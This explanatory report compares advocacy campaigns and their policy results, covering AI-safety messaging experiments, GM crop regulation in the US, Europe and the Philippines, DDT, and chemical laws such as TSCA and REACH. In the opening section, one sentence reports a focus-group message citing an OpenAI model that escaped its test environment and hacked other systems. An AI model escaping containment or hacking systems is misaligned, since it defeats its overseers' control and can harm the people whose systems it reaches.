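There is even less evidence on party differences. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while messages about extinction did badly with nearly everyone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. One argument for safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with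 present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe.

Focus groups can show that an argument is worth testing, but without random assignment they can't show how many people it persuades. Messages that appeal to both sides now, in focus groups or other tests, may also work differently once party leaders oppose each other on AI, such as in an election campaign. So far, party leaders mostly have not done so. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue, using a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's polling, majorities of both American parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

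### From opinion to a workable rule

Almost all of these experiments measure attitudes within minutes of a single exposure. Vandeweerdt suggests that the effects of individual articles might add up or might fade. Nobody has shown which is more common. None of the experiments recorded how people later voted, and a small rise in average support may not change any votes if the people whose views changed don't care much about the issue.

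Governments can also respond to protesters in ways that a survey would miss. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* notes that several countries have passed stricter protest laws in reaction to climate activism. A protest might therefore make later protests riskier even if it doesn't change public opinion.

Even a lasting gain in support for regulation would leave open what a law should contain. Someone who signs a petition for AI regulation has not chosen between safety tests before release, liability for harm and an outright ban, or weighed the drawbacks of each. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots could lead to mandatory testing and independent audits, which would also help against larger dangers. They accept that it might instead lead only to age limits or symbolic bans, or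 provoke the industry to organise against regulation. The messages that motivate people best may also produce the demands that legislators can meet most easily. If voters are angry about electricity bills near a data centre, a legislator can offer them lower bills without changing how AI models are tested.

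## Genetic engineering in the United States, Europe and developing countries

The same genetically modified (GM) crops, sold by many of the same companies, reached the United States and Europe in the mid-1990s. Activists in both places opposed them with similar arguments. American regulators approved dozens of GM crops, while European governments approved none between late 1998 and 2004. Some AI campaigners now study that halt as a model. Researchers have since had thirty years to study the crops' effects, and their findings can help show whether Europe's stricter rules were also better.

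### Asilomar and Cambridge

The first limits on genetic engineering came from scientists. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He had planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but stopped because he feared the altered bacteria might spread to people. According to the Sentience Institute, which studies social movements and technology, Berg then organised the 1975 Asilomar conference. There, about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors agreed on voluntary guidelines, such as building containment into the design of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

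Most of the scientists at Asilomar wanted the research to continue, and they said little about who should control it. That question came up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Biologists who opposed the plan took their case to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who held public hearings. The city council asked for a pause and appointed a board of residents. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules with a few extra safeguards. The council agreed in early 1977.

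The dispute delayed the researchers by about seven months, but it also led people outside the profession to check its judgement, which they mostly confirmed. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the local law evidently did not drive the industry away, and settled rules may have helped to attract it.

### Rifkin's lawsuits and the American framework

In 1983 the NIH approved a field trial in which University of California scientists would spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to lack a gene that helps ice form. Jeremy Rifkin, an author and activist who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued. He argued that the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects of releasing engineered organisms, as federal law required. A judge blocked the trial in 1984 and barred the NIH from approving others. An appeals court lifted the wider ban in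 1985 but kept the order against the potato trial until the NIH had done a better assessment.

The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, and monitoring found no environmental harm. Bacteria lacking the gene also occur in nature, so a disaster had always been unlikely. The delay seems to have prevented no damage, though Rifkin was right that the agency had examined the question too casually. Distrust of companies also had some basis, since in 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency fined a firm for injecting similar bacteria into trees on its roof without permission.

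That year the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which the Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* compares with later European law. The framework divided GM products among three agencies that already regulated pesticides, plant pests and food. This arrangement didn't require a new law from Congress, and it left opponents with no bill to fight and no single regulator to pressure. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most GM foods would not need its approval before sale.

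Rifkin's suits may have hastened this outcome. Companies wanted a federal system that would satisfy judges and reassure the public, and the White House began work on one in 1984, the year of the injunction. If the suits did contribute, adversarial pressure helped produce a durable framework far more permissive than Rifkin wanted.

### How campaigners closed the European market

The European Community passed a law specifically for GM organisms in 1990. It required developers to get approval for each product and gave national governments a say in the decision. Few people took much notice for some years. GM tomato purée went on sale in British supermarkets in early 1996, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and sold well.

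In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow" disease. That autumn the first American GM soybeans arrived, mixed with ordinary ones. Many processed foods contain soya, so shoppers could no longer choose as they had with the tomato purée. The beef and soya issues were scientifically unrelated, but the authorities vouching for the soya had just been wrong about the beef. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* argues that a crisis in the EU gave more authority to groups opposed to GM organisms, which linked the risks to demands for openness and public participation. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France.

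Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups then concentrated on supermarkets. A retailer has little reason to defend GM ingredients, because most of the savings go to farmers and seed companies. Suppose a chain sells £10 billion of food a year and makes a 5% profit. If it loses 1% of its sales to competitors, its profit falls by £5 million. If replacing GM soya costs £2 million, the chain should replace it, whatever its managers think about safety. Shell faced the same kind of choice over the Brent Spar.

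Once one retail chain drops GM ingredients, it can advertise the fact, and the others stand to lose more customers. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. The other large British chains followed over the next year or so, many of them in early 1999, during a burst of newspaper coverage of a disputed experiment in which rats ate GM potatoes. Unilever and Nestlé soon made similar announcements for their British products. With few buyers left, farmers and importers had little reason to handle GM food crops, even where the law allowed them.

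In 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a genetically modified (GM) maize that the EU had approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had laws on labelling and tracing GM products. Approval required 62 of the member states' 87 votes, so 26 votes were enough to block it, and these five countries had 30. The European Commission had the legal power to approve products when the governments deadlocked, but chose not to use it.

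The EU passed the labelling and tracing laws in 2003 and approved a GM sweetcorn in May 2004. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the governments' halt on approvals had caused undue delay. Neither the new approvals nor the ruling brought GM food back to many European shelves, because companies now had to label it and retailers still did not want it. The supermarkets have kept to their decision for more than twenty years since the halt ended. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, and American farmers grew more than 70 million.

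### Why similar campaigns had different results

Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, point out that the movement against agricultural biotechnology began in the United States, some thirty years before they wrote. The popular explanation that Europeans care more about food or are more cautious about technology can't account for why organised opposition started in the country where it achieved least, although culture may have affected how many people listened.

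*Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) gives an explanation closer to Olson's. Public outrage made it easier for European campaign groups to organise, and the EU's several levels of government gave them many places to block a decision. The campaigns also split the producers, as retailers and food companies abandoned the seed companies. In the United States, seed companies, food companies and farmers stayed united, public anger was weaker, and regulation was centralised in agencies that largely shut the campaigners out.

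Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, put more weight on the structure of the food industry. In the late 1990s the British movement effectively closed the market for GM food, while the American movement had a negligible impact. They attribute much of the difference to each country's supply chain organisation and business culture. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, a large share under their own brands. Campaigners could change what nearly everyone ate by persuading five or six companies, and each company knew that a scandal would damage its own brand. American retailing was more fragmented and relied more on manufacturers' brands. Schurman, in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, also treats industry structure as a main reason for the movement's success in Western Europe.

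Farm interests explain part of the difference. About half of American soybeans were GM by 1999, so a ban would have hurt many farmers. Europe grows little soy, and few of its farmers lost anything when supermarkets rejected the American beans. Simple protectionism does not explain the difference, because several of the companies that lost most when the halt closed the European market were themselves European, including Novartis and Zeneca.

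With only two places to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The explanations also overlap, since the retail structure partly caused the split among producers. But they all imply that similar tactics had very different effects depending on whether campaigners could find a powerful company or government with little to lose by joining them.

American campaigners won a state law in Vermont that required labels on GM food from July 2016. Within a month, Congress overrode it with a weaker national requirement that let companies put the information behind a scannable code. The food companies that had opposed state labels supported the national law because it spared them a different rule in each state.

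### Whether the stricter rules were better

The evidence on food safety strongly contradicts the campaigners' claims. The US National Academies of Sciences, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), reviewed some 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than food from conventional ones. Its committee compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in Western Europe, where they mostly had not, and saw no difference that GM food would explain. Europe's restrictions made this comparison possible, although it could miss small effects.

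The environmental results are more mixed. Many GM crops either make a protein that poisons certain insects (Bt crops, named after the bacterium that supplies the gene) or survive a weedkiller, so that farmers can spray the whole field. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), Klümper and Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22% and reduced pesticide use by 37%. The benefits were larger for Bt crops and in developing countries.

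Campaigners had warned that herbicide-tolerant crops would lead to heavier spraying, and they were partly right. Charles Benbrook (2012), a critic of the industry, estimated that these crops increased American herbicide use by 239 million kilograms between 1996 and 2011, while Bt crops cut insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Weight is a crude measure because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, and glyphosate, the main herbicide involved, is less toxic than many it replaced. But glyphosate-resistant weeds spread, and the National Academies called them a major agricultural problem.

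European law was poorly aimed at the harm from herbicide spraying. Breeders can produce herbicide-tolerant crops by conventional methods, and these fell outside the GM rules, while a GM crop that reduced spraying faced the full approval process. A rule on how farmers use herbicides would have dealt with the harm more directly. Europe also kept importing tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it GM, to feed animals whose meat needed no GM label. European farmers and seed companies therefore gave up the technology, while much of the spraying took place in the Americas instead.

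Estimates of what Europe lost depend on what is counted. In *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation*, Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) calculated that if Europe had grown GM crops as widely as the United States, greenhouse gas emissions would have fallen by an amount equal to 7.5% of those from European farming. Most of the reduction would come from less land being cleared elsewhere as European yields rose, an effect that is hard to predict. ITIF, a think tank friendly to industry, blames the rules for a "general collapse" of agricultural biotechnology in Europe, with academic laboratories abandoning the field (*Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy*, 2022). The rules may be to blame, but supermarkets' refusal to sell GM products would have discouraged investment even under lenient rules.

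Many campaigners also objected to a few corporations controlling seeds, and evidence that the food is safe does not address that objection. But strict rules can increase this corporate control. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist at Wageningen University, argues that costly approval reduces the number of new products and concentrates the industry. A multinational can spread the cost of a safety dossier over millions of hectares, which a university or small seed company usually cannot. Campaigners who wanted less corporate control might have achieved more by pushing for patent restrictions or public money for testing.

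### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the usual example of a GM crop that opposition has kept from poor people. Scientists added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) uses an estimate that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

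Wesseler and Zilberman estimated how much health India lost because Golden Rice was delayed. They measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. They assumed that farmers could have had the rice in 2002 and that approval came ten years late, and they used the more pessimistic of two published scenarios for how much the rice would help. They put the loss at about 1.4 million life years, or 2.0 million without the usual 3% annual discount on future benefits.

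Wesseler and Zilberman then estimated how worried the Indian government must have been to accept that loss. At $500 per life year, introducing the rice immediately was worth about $2.76 billion. They assumed that the government expected to wait ten years for better information and saw a 50% chance that its worries would prove unfounded. Under those assumptions, waiting was worth $1.07 billion. To choose waiting, the government must have counted its worries as a cost of at least the difference, about $1.70 billion, or $199 million a year over the decade. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

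The $199 million is inferred from the delay without measuring what activists did, so it would be the same if officials had been slow for some other reason. It also depends heavily on the assumed odds that the government's worries would prove unfounded. If the government had been certain of that, the threshold would fall from $1.70 billion to $0.63 billion. The estimate of life years does not depend on those odds or on the $500, but it does depend on the rice being ready in 2002.

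There is good reason to doubt that activists were to blame for the delay in Golden Rice. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that they were, according to Washington University's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Washington University also reported that in 2016 breeders were still having trouble producing varieties that yielded as well as ordinary rice. The first version, developed in 1999, contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, while later ones contained up to 35.

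Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation helped cause the breeding problems. Regulators approve each insertion of the new genes separately. Testing several at once would have been very expensive, so breeders chose one insertion and crossed it into local varieties. That insertion turned out to reduce yields, and they had to start again with another. The rules are therefore partly responsible for a delay that looks purely technical. Activists are only partly responsible for the rules, since governments would have regulated GM crops to some extent anyway. The 1.4 million life years are therefore a better estimate of what India would have gained from having a good Golden Rice ten years earlier than of the harm protesters did.

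### The Philippine courts

The effect of activism is much clearer in the Philippines, where Golden Rice had its permits and farmers had begun to plant it. Greenpeace Southeast Asia, the farmers' and scientists' group Masipag and others went to court, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant Bt eggplant (Pulta, 2024, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). The court issued a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. It reasoned that without "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, good or bad, the government should act to avoid serious and irreversible damage.

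The court also froze all applications for GM organisms until the government improved its risk assessments, but later withdrew that part of the order, according to the Inquirer. PhilRice, the public institute that developed the local Golden Rice, appealed to the Supreme Court. The appeal was still undecided in December 2025, when Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that even government projects to support the two crops had stopped.

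No new crop could meet a standard of full certainty. Applied literally, the standard protects against wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals. The Philippines has also applied it unevenly. Filipino farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of GM maize in early 2025, and in April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, which has extra iron and zinc.

Blocking the eggplant may have done more harm than blocking the rice. Eggplant farmers spray heavily against a caterpillar that bores into the fruit, and Bt eggplant kills the caterpillar with much less spraying. *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Bangladesh, which has allowed the crop since 2014. Bt eggplant raised yields by about half and cut spending on pesticides by more than a third. The benefits of Golden Rice in the Philippines are less certain, because the country has greatly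 reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* describes deficient children as relatively scarce there, and Wesseler and Zilberman accept that the deficiency has fallen.

Campaigners say the usual account of Golden Rice leaves out the people the crop is supposed to help. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American group critical of GM crops, complains that US journalists ignored Philippine farm organisations and treated opposition as scientific ignorance, when the basic issue was who controls the technology. Others call Golden Rice a Trojan horse for more profitable GM crops. Its developers offered the technology free for humanitarian use, which weakens the complaint about control for this crop, but Golden Rice could still make other GM crops easier to sell if it became popular.

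The complaint about consent has better support. Wesseler and Zilberman cite a study which found that the beta-carotene in Golden Rice was as useful to Chinese children as pure beta-carotene in oil. The journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper ethical approval and the parents' full consent. The measurements may well be correct, but if scientists feed children a disputed food without properly telling their parents, it is reasonable for people to ask whether the same has happened to others.

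Both sides now try to influence the Philippine courts. Greenpeace sued over field trials of the GM eggplant in *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri–Biotech Applications, Inc. v. Greenpeace* and won in the Supreme Court in 2015. The court reversed itself the next year because the trials were already over. ISAAA, which lost in 2015, promotes agricultural biotechnology. In autumn 2026, it and the industry association CropLife held a two-day event for Philippine judges that included a tour of a seed plant, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Representatives of the Supreme Court attended. The speakers described GM crops as safe and beneficial, which fits most of the evidence, but the event gave the companies access to judges that the farmers' groups did not have.

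### Europe's rules on gene editing

Newer techniques can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without adding genes from an unrelated species. Some of the resulting plants are indistinguishable from ones that nature or conventional breeding could produce. The French farmers' union Confédération Paysanne and other groups went to court to have such plants treated as GM organisms, and in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing GM law covered them.

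The victory did not last. EU governments responded by asking the Commission for a study, which concluded in 2021 that the law was unfit for gene-edited plants. The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and Parliament and the governments adopted it on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover these plants, and the Commission has to write the detailed procedures.

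European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), the text of the law, divides the plants into two categories:

- Category 1 plants are ones that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Developers must show that a plant meets limits on the size and number of its genetic changes, and it is then exempt from the GM rules.
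- Category 2 covers all other plants made with the same techniques. They still need authorisation under the GM rules, with some adjustments.

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. According to the law, herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a reason to regulate all such crops, but the law does so only for edited ones. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours the technology, objects that the exclusion may hold back farming with less ploughing, which herbicide-tolerant crops have helped to spread in the United States. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti add in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform does not cover edited farm animals or microorganisms.

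The EU law on edited plants is a large defeat for the campaigners. In 2024 Parliament had demanded labels on food from these plants, methods for detecting them and a ban on patenting them. Meunier's *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (2026) reports that the final text requires labels only on seed and, on patents, offers a voluntary code of conduct and a group of experts. VLOG, the German association for GM-free food, says in *New EU rules* (2026) that shoppers will have to rely on voluntary organic and GM-free seals.

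The core of the change improves the quality of regulation, because regulators have little reason to expect one of two genetically equivalent plants to be riskier. The loss of labels is the weaker part, because some consumers object to how a plant was made or who owns the patent, and a label would let them act on that objection even if the plant is harmless. But no laboratory test could tell identical plants apart, so tracing them through the food supply would mean keeping records for every shipment.

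The change also supports Bernauer and Meins's account. In the 1990s retailers and food companies stopped supporting the seed companies. In 2026 a coalition of 30 European farm and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), and so did the main European farm lobby. Other things had also changed, including the technology and, after the 2024 elections, the Parliament. The campaigners are returning to the tactic that worked before. GMWatch reports that Save Our Seeds plans to keep telling retailers which products contain edited plants.

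### Whether the issue divided the parties

Schurman and Munro (2010), in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, call the arguments over GM crops "both deeply polarized and deeply polarizing", meaning that the two camps hardly understand each other. In the United States, these camps have not matched political parties. In *The New Food Fights* (2016), the Pew Research Center found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for health than other food.

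European parties differ more, but they divide along unusual lines. The table shows the vote of Parliament's environment committee on the gene-editing text, as counted by the French news site Inf'OGM, and the full Parliament's June 2026 vote on one of the critics' amendments, from HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*.

| Political group | Committee members for and against the text | Share of group backing the amendment |
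|---|---|---|
| The Left | 1 for, 4 against | 95% |
| Greens | 0 for, 5 against | 87% |
| Social Democrats | 7 for, 9 against | 68% |
| Renew (liberals) | 8 for, 1 against | 16% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 24 for, 0 against | 5% |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 7 for, 1 against | 27% |
| Patriots (far right) | 11 for, 0 against | 22% |
| Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 for, 3 against | 85% |

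The left was mostly against the law and the right mostly for it, but the Social Democrats split and one of the two far-right groups voted with the Greens. Of the members who voted, more than half of the Poles and Germans backed the amendment, compared with about one in seven Swedes.

Disagreement over GM crops did not follow the usual blocs, so opponents could find allies in governments of different parties, which helped them hold a blocking minority in 1999. These alliances did not protect what the opponents had won; the European halt lasted while enough governments and businesses saw nothing to gain from the crops, and the rules on gene editing loosened once farmers and food companies decided they could gain from it.

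## Chemicals: lawsuits, weak laws and repeated reform

Campaigners against toxic chemicals have been right about harm more often than campaigners against GM food, who were mostly wrong about its safety. But for decades American law made it hard for regulators to act on warnings about chemicals.

### How lawsuits ended most American use of DDT

The insecticide DDT protected Allied troops from typhus and malaria in the Second World War, and farmers adopted it soon afterwards. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson argued that heavy spraying was killing wildlife and producing insects that DDT could no longer kill. Between 1963 and 1969, four government committees recommended phasing it out. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), American use of DDT fell from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to under 12 million in the early 1970s, as insects became resistant, better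 pesticides appeared, and public concern and government restrictions grew.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) grew out of a lawsuit against DDT spraying on Long Island. In 1969 it petitioned the Department of Agriculture, which then regulated pesticides, to suspend all remaining uses of DDT. Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) describes what followed. The department moved against only four minor uses, and EDF sued. A court told the department to reconsider, but it reached the same decision. EPA took over pesticide regulation in December 1970. A month later, under a court order that EDF had won, it began proceedings to cancel every remaining use. After a seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses, the hearing examiner recommended keeping DDT on the market. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him in June 1972 and ended nearly all uses on crops.

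The courts made officials start a formal process on DDT and give reasons instead of doing nothing, but never told the government to ban it. The lawsuits probably sped up and completed a decline in DDT use that was already well under way. Moving the decision out of a department that served farmers may have mattered as much.

The ban was sound. DDT builds up in food chains and thins the eggshells of birds of prey, and bald eagles and peregrine falcons recovered after farmers stopped using it. More than 80% of the DDT used in 1970–72 was applied to cotton, where substitutes existed. Some of these were more immediately dangerous to farm workers, so the government ran a programme to teach people to handle them. EPA could still allow emergency uses. It let the Forest Service spray DDT against a moth epidemic in 1974, but refused Louisiana's request to put 2.25 million pounds on cotton the next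 year.

### Whether the ban caused malaria deaths

Ruckelshaus's DDT order exempted public health uses and exports, though critics have accused Carson and her successors of causing millions of deaths by taking DDT away from malaria programmes. EDF can't take credit for the exemptions, since it appealed against the one for public health and lost. The appeal concerned use in the United States, which had already eliminated malaria.

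In *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Cohen, Smith and colleagues reviewed 75 occasions when malaria returned after control programmes had reduced it. Researchers had attributed 68 of them at least partly to programmes weakening, most often because money ran short. In India, for example, American aid supplied the DDT that helped reduce malaria to about 100,000 cases in 1965. When the aid ended, India fell more than 30% short of the insecticide it needed, and by 1976 it had 6 million cases. The DDT shortage that helped malaria return there began seven years before the American ban on DDT.

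Carson's defenders sometimes overstate their case too. An article in Prospect attributes the failure of the worldwide malaria eradication campaign largely to mosquitoes that had become resistant through overuse of insecticides, especially on farms. Cohen and colleagues found that researchers had blamed insecticide or drug resistance for only 24 of the 75 resurgences. Only about one in six of the suggested causes rested on detailed analysis, so the counts of causes are uncertain.

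DDT's bad reputation later did some harm. Prospect quotes a World Health Organization official as saying that donors sometimes insisted on another insecticide even where the evidence favoured DDT. There seems to be no good estimate of how many people died as a result. South Africa's experience shows the danger of switching. *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (Van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017) reports that South Africa replaced DDT with another insecticide in its worst-affected region in 1996. A mosquito species resistant to the new insecticide returned, malaria rose sharply, and the country went back to DDT.

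In 2000, as governments negotiated a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, 260 environmental groups joined a campaign to eliminate DDT. Two malaria specialists objected in *Doctoring malaria, badly* (Attaran, Maharaj and Liroff, 2000) that spraying the inside of a house takes about two grams of DDT per square metre and releases little outdoors. The World Wildlife Fund had wanted a deadline for ending all use, but it gave this up and, according to *Reason* magazine, accepted a South African proposal to exempt disease control. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 contains that exemption. The campaigners had asked for too much, and other outsiders who knew more about malaria helped to correct them.

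The exemption has proved useful. Ten years later, Tren and Roberts noted in *DDT Paradox* (2011) that southern African health ministers still considered DDT necessary. Mosquitoes' resistance to DDT is now reducing its value. In 2020 tests in one district of the Indian state of Odisha, DDT killed only 28% of malaria mosquitoes, according to *Mapping the Insecticide Resistance Landscape of Malaria Vectors in Odisha, India (1993–2024)*.

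### A law that put the burden of proof on the regulator

American companies must register a pesticide before they sell it, so EDF could challenge the registration. Most other chemicals came under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. EPA reviewed new chemicals under this law, but tens of thousands already on sale could stay on the market untested (Rothschild 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*). To restrict one of these, EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", taking costs into account, and then choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy.

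The burden of proof decides what happens when nobody knows whether a chemical is safe. Suppose 100 untested chemicals are on sale, 10 are harmful, and testing one costs $1 million. If the regulator must prove harm and can afford five tests a year, it needs 20 years to check them all. Companies have little reason to help, because a test can only hurt a product that is already on sale. If producers must show their chemicals are safe, they will test them quickly or withdraw them. They will also withdraw harmless chemicals that earn less than the cost of the test. Moving the burden to producers therefore reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful refusals. This shift also applies Milgrom and Roberts's point that officials learn more when they treat a company's silence as bad news.

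EPA chose asbestos, a well-known cause of cancer, as its test case. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, estimating that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million per life. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that EPA could use TSCA against it. But to justify a ban, EPA had to show that every less burdensome option was inadequate. It had compared a total ban only with no further action, and had not worked out how many lives labels or stricter workplace controls would save. Some parts of the ban also looked very expensive, such as banning asbestos pipe, which would save about three lives at $43–76 million each. EPA replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, but it had chosen not to count them. It had also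 refused to consider the harm from substitutes, some of which cause cancer.

Nakayama (1992) defended the decision in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* as a check on wasteful regulation. Some of the court's criticisms were fair, since a ban that replaces one carcinogen with another may not help anyone. But because of the decision, EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under this part of TSCA for a quarter of a century. Officials and environmental groups concluded that if EPA could not ban asbestos under the law, it could not ban any chemical.

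Rothschild's study of EPA's internal records challenges this conclusion. The White House budget office, which the asbestos industry had lobbied heavily, caused much of the ten-year delay. EPA had ignored risks to the general population, assumed that protective equipment would shield workers, and refused to put a dollar value on the lives saved. Rothschild argues that the ban would have passed the law's cost-benefit test with a fuller analysis. If so, EPA could have met its burden of proof for asbestos, but there were decades of medical evidence against asbestos and hardly any against most other chemicals.

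### What campaigners traded in 2016

With EPA inactive, campaigners turned to the states and to companies that bought chemicals. By the early 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. After Maine restricted bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products. In *Why passage of the Lautenberg Act is a really big deal*, Denison (2016) credits such pressure with getting the chemical industry to accept federal reform in 2009. Denison worked for EDF, but a law firm's review, *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, also says that state laws gave reform momentum. Companies wanted preemption, a national rule that would override state laws.

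Reform bills with only Democratic support had failed year after year. In 2013 Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican ally of the industry, agreed on a compromise. EDF worked to improve it, while other groups attacked it, including the 450-member coalition Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families. When a revised bill appeared in 2015, Senator Barbara Boxer of California said the industry had written it, citing computer coding in a draft that identified the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby group. According to Claims Journal's *Chemical Regulation Overhaul Bill Faces Opposition in Senate* (2015), a sponsor's staff replied that the council was one of many groups, including environmental ones, that had suggested edits.

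The final law, the Lautenberg Act, passed the House by 403 votes to 12 in May 2016 and the Senate by a voice vote in June. EPA must now ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and weigh them only when choosing a remedy. The law dropped the "least burdensome" test, required safety reviews of chemicals already in use, and set deadlines that citizens can enforce in court. In return, if EPA finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states can't restrict that use.

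The groups that held out seem to have improved the deal. An early draft would have blocked new state restrictions as soon as EPA began studying a high-priority chemical. The final law gave states up to a year and a half to act first and protected restrictions they already had. Boxer told the Senate, in remarks published by GovInfo, that she could not have negotiated important improvements without the coalition. *Statement from Andy Igrejas, the Director of Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families* also describes the final bill as substantially changed from the 2013 version, which many had seen as a rollback of federal and state powers. Boxer and Igrejas both had an interest in crediting the holdouts, but the changes are on record.

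EDF's willingness to negotiate mattered too. A bill that every environmental group opposed would have lost many Democrats, and earlier bills that the industry opposed had failed. Some holdouts were still unhappy with the law, including the Environmental Working Group (2016), which said it put the companies' interests above the public's.

Rothschild thinks the negotiators also asked for the wrong thing. They gave up state powers largely to remove costs from decisions about risk, because they believed cost-benefit analysis had defeated the asbestos ban. But an agency can understate a risk without mentioning costs, by leaving out some of the ways people are exposed. The first Trump administration did this by excluding exposures that other laws covered. Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families sued, and in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could not ignore asbestos already in buildings. In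 2024, EPA banned the last type of asbestos still used in the United States, but gave some factories up to 12 years to stop using it.

### Europe moves the burden to producers

The European Union adopted a different rule in 2006. Under REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register the substance and supply safety data, or it can't sell it.

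| Question | TSCA, 1976 | TSCA since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an untested chemical already in use stay on sale? | Yes | Yes, until EPA reviews and restricts it | Not without the registration data required for its volume |
| Can a new chemical go on sale? | Yes, unless EPA objects in time | Only after EPA makes a safety finding | Only after the company registers it |
| Who must justify a ban? | EPA, counting costs and ruling out milder remedies | EPA, counting costs only when it chooses the remedy | Authorities, except that companies need permission to use certain very dangerous substances |

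REACH drew some of the heaviest lobbying the EU had seen. A study for German industry predicted that REACH might eliminate up to 2.35 million jobs in Germany. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany jointly urged the European Commission to protect the industry's competitiveness, and the Bush administration lobbied against the plan. On the other side, the World Wildlife Fund tested the blood of European politicians and published the industrial chemicals it found. Such tests measure exposure, not harm, but they made the issue personal for people about to vote on it.

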